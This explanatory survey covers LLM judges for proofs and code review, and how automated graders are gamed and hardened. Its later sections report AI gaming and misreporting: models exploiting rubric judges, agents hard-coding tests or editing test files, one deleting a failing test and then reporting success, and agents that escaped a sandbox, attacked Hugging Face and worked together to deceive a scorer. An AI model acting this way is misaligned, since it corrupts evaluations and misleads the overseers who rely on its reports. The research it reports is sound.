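ProofBench, the collection of 435 model-written proofs, allows this kind of comparison. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade 41% of the proofs. The experts' grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they settled their differences by discussion.

Six models then graded the proofs with different amounts of context. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest error:

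| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. The other five models all did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both.

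Without context, all six models scored too high on average, but not by the same amount for every proof. o3 overscored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points, but gave strong proofs (5 to 7 points) about 0.8 points less than it did with context. Ma and colleagues think a judge without context can't tell how much of the problem a proof has solved. In the USAMO problem about polynomials, for example, an argument that two polynomials have a zero in the same position is correct and looks substantial. Without the rest of the solution, a judge can't tell that more than half of the points are for later steps.

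The average bias therefore depends on the mix of work being graded. Most of the proofs in ProofBench were far from complete, so o3 had many chances to score too high. On a set of mostly good proofs, its scores might be too low on average.

Some of the improvement came from giving o3 the same marking scheme the experts used. When Ma and colleagues gave it a new scheme instead, its accuracy fell, even when the same model and prompt had produced both schemes. A judge that agrees with experts when it uses their scheme may agree less with experts who use a different one.

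ProofGrader, the best judge in the study, runs o3 five times with both kinds of context and takes the median score. Its mean error was 0.93, compared with an average of 0.98 for single runs, and it came within one point of the experts' score 77.7% of the time. That rate is below the experts' agreement with one another.

ProofGrader did better at choosing between proofs. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and ProofGrader picked the one it scored highest. Experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 out of 7, while the best possible choices would have averaged 4.62. The choices of a judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank proofs it had put in the same category.

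### Single proofs and averages

Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human grades. Models see only the problem and the proof, and sort each proof into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.3%.

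ProofAutoGrader's results look far better. Its average scores for 14 public models correlated with human scores at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. It had the reference solution and guidelines, but its task was also easier, because each average covers 30 problems and many of its errors cancel out. The 14 models also varied greatly in ability, which makes them easier to rank. When it scored 170 internal Google systems, which were probably more alike, the correlation fell to 0.87. Luong and colleagues recommend that people still check individual grades, because ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed a large logical error or was too harsh on a correct but unconventional proof.

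Language-model judges were nearly perfect when they only had to compare a final answer with a key. One grader built from Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 791 of 800 answers, accepting one wrong answer and rejecting eight right ones. Unlike a simple checker, a language model can usually handle an answer in an unexpected format.

Zhang and colleagues ran ProofAutoGrader's prompt on all 1,000 proofs with o4-mini, a smaller model, which categorized 56.1% correctly. In the earlier study, o4-mini categorized 47.3% correctly without the reference and guidelines. The two studies may have used different settings, but the gain fits what ProofBench found about context.

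An automated system then spent 200 rounds revising the grader, which raised its accuracy in choosing the right category to 60.1%. The changes included sharper boundaries between categories, such as a rule that a proof with major steps missing gets 1 point rather than 6. Up to 200 of the 1,000 proofs had been available during tuning, so the gain on new proofs may be smaller. The average difference between the grader's scores and the experts' hardly changed, falling from 17.8% of the scale to 17.5%.

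### Errors planted in correct proofs

The proofs in these benchmarks contain whatever mistakes the models happened to make. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, wanted to control the mistakes. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, picked a target score at random, and inserted mistakes, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that would lower the solution to that score under the marking scheme. Two experts independently graded the 48 resulting solutions.

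The experts' weighted kappa was 0.76, and their scores were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, none of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached 0.70, a level that some guidance on automated scoring treats as acceptable. Without these materials, the highest kappa was 0.53.

Ospanov and colleagues examined four models more closely. The first two columns of numbers below show the most common score in 16 attempts, and the last two show results from their MABGrader method. All four models had the reference and scheme.

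| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias | Kappa with MABGrader | Bias with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four were too generous by more than a point, even with the same kinds of context that removed o3's bias on ProofBench. Both the models and the work were different. A planted error is in a proof that otherwise follows the reference solution closely, so a judge that compares the two texts finds that they mostly match. This may also be why context helped less here, raising kappa by an average of only 0.06. A few small models did worse with context because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

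Taking the most common of 16 scores raised kappa by only about 5% compared with using a single score. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary little, so they repeated most of their mistakes.

MABGrader makes the model consider scores it wouldn't have chosen. The model first writes a justification for each score from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one justification is, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. In each round, it rates the score with the highest value of

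*μ* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*)

where *μ* is that score's average rating so far, *N* is the number of times the model has rated it, *t* is the round and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for scores with few ratings, so the model doesn't settle too early on the first one that looks good. The first eight of the 16 rounds cover each score once, and the other eight go to the strongest candidates and those still in doubt.

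The method greatly improved two of the models and barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already the best. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so the exact figures are uncertain. MABGrader needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't grade attempts at unsolved problems.

### What misleads a judge

Ma and colleagues looked at 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's runs often differed from the experts by at least two points. When ProofGrader scored too high, the proof often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used an impressive technique, but its central claim was false. ProofGrader also tended to treat a fatal error as a small gap in the explanation. When it scored too low, it had often penalised an early mistake in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or demanded a justification for something trivial. Scoring too high and scoring too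 low were about equally common.

Judges may also favour work from their own model. Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly underscored o3's. However, R1 overscored Gemini's proofs by 0.96 points, nearly as much as its own, and o3 also graded Gemini's most leniently. Gemini may therefore have overscored its own proofs because they looked more correct than they were, rather than because they were its own.

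A correct answer with a bad explanation is the hardest work to judge for a grader who cares about method. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. Each model answered a question correctly but gave a deliberately wrong explanation, without admitting that the explanation was wrong. The same model then received the question and the response, and had to say whether the answer was right and the reasoning wrong.

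The expected reply was "yes", and the models gave it about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-4o always said "yes", while GPT-5 said it slightly less than half the time. In a version where the answer was wrong too, the models gave the expected reply about 90% of the time on average. In another, where the answer was correct but the explanation left out a necessary step, they did no better than chance.

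These figures measure whether a model's reply matches the kind of explanation it was asked to write, and nobody checked the explanations against an expert's judgement. If GPT-5 was asked for a wrong explanation but wrote a sound one, it would be right to reply "no" afterwards, even though the expected reply was always "yes". A model that tends to say "yes" would do well, so GPT-4o's perfect result is weak evidence that it is good at finding bad reasoning. An incomplete explanation is harder to define than a wrong one, because people disagree about how much a solution can leave out.

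Self-agreement may not be a good sign. In a separate set of medical cases, models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified. But within a single model, greater consistency on a topic didn't predict more mistakes on it.

### Reviewing code that passes its tests

A grader can run code as well as read it. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). All 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a later check of every label.

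The reviewer got the issue and the project's code with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stricter tests. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

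| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting the model accepted almost half of the wrong patches. At low effort, some reviews were very shallow, and the model accepted the patch in every review where it did no thinking.

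Suppose a project receives 100 patches that pass its tests, and 17 of them are wrong, roughly the share that the stricter tests reject for Django. Opus at medium effort would accept about 8 of the wrong patches and 78 of the 83 correct ones. About 91% of the accepted patches would be correct, compared with 83% of the original 100. This is a useful improvement, but someone else would still have to find many faults.

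These results are less serious if some of the patches counted as wrong are acceptable. A language model checked whether the issue required the behaviour that each patch got wrong. It judged that the behaviour was required for only 6 of the 55 patches and not required for 32, with the rest unclear or not assessed. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the 6 and 17 of the 32. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong, but either misjudged its importance or reasonably decided that the issue didn't cover it.

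Familiarity with a problem may also mislead a reviewer. Given only the issues, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines the issues already contained, presumably because it had seen the fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it remembered completely, compared with 27% for issues whose fix it remembered only in part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, without checking them against the issue. But the issues whose fixes it remembered completely may also have been harder to review.

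The researchers revised 11 labels after seeing the verdicts, which could have favoured the reviewers. With the original labels, Opus looked worse, accepting 55% of the wrong patches at both medium and high effort. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of AI review.

### Whether newer models grade better

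Better models have made better judges. GPT-4o's mean error on ProofBench without context was 3.0 points, nearly twice o3's. But being better at solving problems doesn't always make a model better at grading them. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO earned 65.7% of the points on the harder proof problems used by Luong and colleagues, while o3 earned 20.5%. When the two graded proofs of those problems, o3 put 54.0% in the right category and Gemini 50.2%, although Gemini's average error was slightly smaller.

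Most of the results on proofs come from models released before the summer of 2026, and the latest models may do better. The code reviewers were newer, but what they caught varied far more with the patch under review than with the choice of model and effort. A second reviewer from the same model family would probably miss many of the same faults.

Language models are already reliable enough to match final answers and to rank systems on many problems. With a good marking scheme, they can also choose well among several proofs. They are much less reliable when scoring a single proof without a reference or deciding whether an explanation leaves out something essential.

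In code review, a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. Of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, 146 identified the defect that made the patch wrong. Nearly all rejections included something a person could check, such as an input and the output it produced. Even among the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 identified a real defect that the official fix also had.

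## How automated graders are gamed

Nobody wrote the proofs and patches in those studies to get a high score from the judge that graded them. A grader that is accurate on such work can be much less accurate on work produced to score well. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. The term comes from AI research, but students and writing teachers found ways around automated graders long before anyone trained a language model on a reward.

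### Students who program to the tests

Many programming courses let students resubmit as often as they like and tell them after each attempt which tests failed. This helps students who think about why the tests failed, but others just change something and submit again.

Suppose a student writing the rainfall program doesn't know whether to start the count at 0 or 1, or whether to accept readings with `> 0` or `>= 0`. That leaves four possible programs, so the student needs at most four submissions to find one that passes. If no test includes a reading of 0, two of the four will pass, including one that wrongly leaves out dry days. A student who stops at the first program that passes could end up with either.

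Students who know what the tests contain can also fit their code to them. In mild cases, they add a special rule for the one input that keeps failing. In the extreme case, the program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without calculating anything. Coding agents do this too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often agents hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, using programming problems that make both easy.

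### Essay scorers and fluent nonsense

In 1999, the testing organisation ETS began using a program called e-rater, alongside a human reader, to score essays for business school admissions. On a six-point scale, e-rater's score was within one point of a human reader's for about nine essays in ten. E-rater measured features that good essays tend to have, such as varied sentences, phrases that signal the structure of an argument, and vocabulary suited to the topic, without following the argument itself.

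In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues at ETS invited writing experts to fool e-rater, an automated essay grader. The experts received a detailed description of how it worked and tried to write essays that it would score too high or too low, using topics from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The study compared e-rater's scores with those of two trained readers. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high. One wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and got the top score of 6.

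In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which took up to three keywords and produced a grammatical but meaningless essay full of impressive words. A commercial essay scorer gave one of these essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6.

The two experiments show that e-rater's agreement with human readers depended on who was writing. Varied sentences and a rich vocabulary are signs of good writing when someone is trying to write well, but BABEL produced those signs directly. Neither experiment shows how often real candidates cheated, because the experts knew far more about e-rater than a candidate would, and nobody can run a generator in an exam hall.

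### Why optimisation finds a grader's errors

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers. If 100 students each submit one bad answer, about two will pass. If one student submits 100 different bad answers to the same question and needs only one to be accepted, that student has an 87% chance of passing (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), assuming the grader's errors are independent. The grader's error rate is the same in both cases.

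If a grader accepts a wrong answer during training, that mistake becomes more likely to happen again. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. All 16 are wrong, but the grader accepts one. The rewards are one 1 and fifteen 0s, with an average of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.242. Group relative policy optimization gives the accepted attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces the wrongly accepted attempt and no other.

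After enough training, the model may produce a kind of work that was rare when the developers tested the grader. For example, one arithmetic checker accepted any answer containing "python". It would have made almost no errors on ordinary answers, which have no reason to contain the word, but the model trained with it ended up solving 0.6% of the problems.

### Training a model on rubric scores

Exploiting an LLM judge with a rubric takes more than one magic word, and it is harder to notice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how it develops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a judge decided whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was

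*R* = (Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|

Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*ₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what the answer should do. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault. Dividing by the total weight gives a reward between 0 and 1.

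Take a question about a sprained ankle, with this rubric:

- Advises resting and raising the ankle (weight 5)
- Says when to see a doctor (weight 3)
- Makes a false claim (weight −2)

An answer that advises only rest, doesn't mention doctors and says nothing false should get (0 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.2. If the judge decides that rest alone meets the first criterion, the answer gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

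To catch such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. This panel had no influence on the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this newly won credit that all three panel members reject:

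exploitation rate = Σ*wNJ* / Σ*wN*

*N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel finds that the answer doesn't meet it. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects the second and third. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as exploited, which is meant to keep the measure conservative.

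The researchers trained the model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers and its exploitation rate during training.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
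| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

At the end of training, a judge that agreed with the panel on five-sixths of the medical criteria was giving nearly two-thirds of its new credit by mistake. The rewards it gave kept rising, while the rewards calculated from the panel's judgements levelled off. Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points on the medical questions.

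The figure could start at 39% even if the model had not yet learned to exploit the judge. The model writes a new answer at each check, so a criterion that the judge credits inconsistently can repeatedly count as a new gain. The rise from 39% is better evidence of exploitation, although part of it could come from real improvements becoming rarer, which would make false credit a larger share of the total. Even then, the rise would be a reason to stop trusting the reward.

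Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, suggest that the weak judge's model did get worse. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The strong judge's model kept its gains. However, another language model graded the HealthBench answers, so this evidence also relies on an LLM judge.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may therefore be wrong, and some of the 15% to 21% may not be exploitation. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. That looks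 like a modest disadvantage, and a developer choosing a cheap judge based on such a test could easily accept it.

### Three ways the judge gave false credit

In 53,447 cases across the four training runs, the judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here also use the ankle question.

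| Error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part of a criterion for the whole | 36.0% | Advises resting and raising the ankle | Advice to rest it |
| Credits something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | Warns that the ankle may be broken | Advice to get an X-ray, with no reason given |
| Accepts a related idea for the right one | 29.4% | Explains how to tell a sprain from a fracture | General information about ankle injuries |

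The judge made the first error despite explicit instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part, unless the parts were just examples. The second error resembles the generosity of the physics lecturers who credited Student E with reasoning that wasn't on the page. A lecturer can at least argue that the student probably knew the missing reasoning, but a model trained with such a judge can learn to leave out whatever the judge will fill in.

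The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model produced more and more of the vague, partly complete answers that the judges already tended to accept, and doesn't seem to have discovered an unusual trick.

### A rubric that rewards including things

Even a judge that made no errors could give the model a higher score for worse answers if the rubric left out something that matters.

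Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained by the strong judge with those from the original, untrained model. With the rubric, the panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same panel chose the original model's answers on 78.4%.

The panel without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training had changed the average ratings like this:

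| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's and contained more false claims. The rubrics help explain why. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% was on criteria that required claims to be true, or something to be absent. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second.

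An expert writing a rubric can list the six things a good answer about ankle sprains should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. This matters little for ordinary answers, because someone who covers all six points usually knows the subject. But a model trained against the rubric can learn to cover them by saying as much as possible, including things that are false or irrelevant.

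I think the 78.4% needs some caution. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the trained model's particular faults, and other instructions might have produced a smaller majority. No people compared the two sets of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between the rubrics' weights and the longer answers is only a correlation, because they didn't train another model with rebalanced rubrics.

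Overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. The drop was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science. Even in science, though, the panel without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of the questions.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer a judge's weaknesses from its disagreements with other models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew what the model could exploit. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. Depending on the training run, that feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout.

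Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight runs across two sets of tasks. In six runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, and its total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, it never learned to do so, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature by accident and so wasn't rewarded for it.

These are the three runs on instruction-following tasks in which the model found the planted feature:

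| Feature rewarded | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Later test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Particular layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The same model scored 31.7 on that test before training and 33.3 after training without a planted feature. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It compares how often the feature appeared in answers that did well on the rubric with how often it appeared in the rest. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in the answers that did well. The higher the ratio, the sooner the hacking began. The three runs on medical questions followed the same order, with hacking beginning at steps 68, 91 and 460.

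Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. If good answers often contain a feature, training reinforces it along with whatever made them good, and the model soon produces it often enough for training to reinforce it for its own effect on the grade. Tests on ordinary work can't easily detect a grader's bias toward such a feature, because the bias causes few errors there, but it may also be the first one a model exploits. E-rater's bias toward a rich vocabulary was of this kind.

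Once hacking had begun, it increased quickly in most runs but more slowly in the layout run. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time.

The bonus was large, since an answer needed a rubric score of only 0.5 to count as successful. A real judge's biases are usually subtler, and several operate together, so these runs are better evidence of the order in which a model finds weaknesses than of how quickly it finds them. The damage also varied. Two of the three hacked medical models still scored higher on HealthBench than the untrained model, though lower than one trained without a planted feature.

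Using a second automated grader doesn't always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, a model that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while one trained without a planted feature scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences they had planted.

### Models that reason about what the grader wants

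A model can game a grader without knowing that it has one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the model saw only the questions during training, not the rubrics. But more capable models sometimes write in their reasoning about how they will be scored.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

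*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as forming a belief about what the grader rewards and acting on it. This differs from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without considering who is grading it. A reward-seeker can do excellent, honest work as long as it believes the grader wants that, and the paper points out that it then behaves exactly like a model that cares about the task.

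To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while some other authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that mentioned neither preference and calculated

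grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in copy 1) − (rate of comprehensions in copy 2)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the other authority and near zero for one that ignored both. The documents must present the two as conflicting, because if they mentioned only the grader's taste, a model might adopt it on the assumption that users shared it.

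The documents set the grader against another authority, either the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general.

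The model's honesty also came to depend on what it believed graders rewarded. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Early in training, whether the model believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task had little effect on whether it kept its promise, but late in training the effect was large.

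To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. That model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version, so a gap well above zero doesn't by itself show that a model reward-hacks. The o3 results come from unfinished versions of an older model, so they don't show how strongly today's released models seek reward.

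An AI model that seeks reward tailors its work to what its particular grader likes. The work is sound wherever the grader can tell sound work from unsound work, but elsewhere a high grade doesn't indicate whether the work is sound.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported for TechRadar that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Other coverage from the same week attributes this finding to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched on 1 December. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's page gives the results for its newest reports, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives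 several others:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure averages 25 scenarios, with five runs of each version of a scenario. Faisal reports a margin of error of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best few models is uncertain, though the difference between 4% and 50% is clear. Anthropic's and Google's newer models do better than the older ones in the table, but the results differ as much between companies as between generations.

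Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage, and deleting a large file that another team is using counts as cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. It says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Other measurements from 2026 are much higher, mostly because they involve harder tasks and earlier models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports on 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less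 cheating. One, by the US standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3% of the records.

In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. Asking the models about it afterwards didn't help much, because they said they had done something wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done as allowed, and they may sincerely have misunderstood the rules.

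MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collects other cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A patch copied from the official fix passes every test and may be sound, so only a record of how the agent worked can reveal the copying.

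The most serious case came in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they weren't supposed to have, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

Agents have fewer reasons to cheat in everyday use, or at least are caught cheating less often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't get to work and then reported the conversion as complete.

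A low cheating rate on a benchmark such as Gray Swan's could mean that a model has stopped looking for shortcuts, or that it recognises a test for cheating and believes the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker may score highly on alignment tests for the second reason. Gray Swan's percentages alone can't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of model would leave the other team's file where it was.

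## Making automated graders harder to game

Developers can make a grader harder to game without knowing why a model games it. They can change the tests, limit how often anyone can try them, rewrite the rubric, or check the grader against something it can't influence.

### Stronger tests

Adding the input 1, 2, 9 to the first three rainfall tests is enough to reject program B, which prints 5 when the average is 4. Any three readings would work, as long as the middle one isn't halfway between the others. But if the test is public, a student can add a line that prints 4 whenever the readings are 1, 2 and 9, and B passes again.

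Hiding the test prevents this, and so does generating new inputs for every grading run. If each test draws three whole numbers from 0 to 9 at random and compares B's output with a correct program's, B would pass one test 13% of the time and three in a row about 0.2% of the time.

Random inputs rarely expose a fault that only an unusual input triggers. *SWE-ABS* describes a more deliberate search. A language model first writes tests from the issue and the reference patch, concentrating on code that the patch affects but the original tests don't run. It then writes faulty versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests, much as B passes the first three rainfall inputs. Three language models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the reference. If a faulty version passes all the new tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If a version equivalent to the reference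 fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch for 251 of the 500 tasks. Without the faulty versions, they did so for only 198. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The cost was about $5 for each of the 251 tasks.

Some of that fall probably comes from tests that are too strict. In one of the paper's examples, the issue was to make Django pass a database password through an environment variable. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches didn't, and they passed the original test because it used only a text password. The new test also uses other types, such as a number. Those patches do behave differently from the reference, but a developer reading the issue might reasonably assume that passwords are text.

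SWE-ABS corrected overly strict tests in 53 tasks, but Shen and colleagues found more when they rechecked 60 patches that the corrected tests had rejected. They reclassified eight as correct. Seven of these had failed because the test checked a detail such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test was broken. A language model used to check the other 52 flagged most of them as possibly failing on behaviour the issue didn't require.

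SWE-ABS also needs a reference patch, so it can't strengthen the tests for a problem nobody has solved. The paper suggests using the stronger tests for training but doesn't try it. The gain may be small, since extra tests barely changed a small coding model's final score in Zhang's experiment.

### Fewer tries

Each score a student gets back reveals something about the tests, even when the tests are hidden. Limiting submissions reduces both this leakage and lucky passes. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, going from 100 tries to five lowers the chance of a lucky pass from 87% to 10%.

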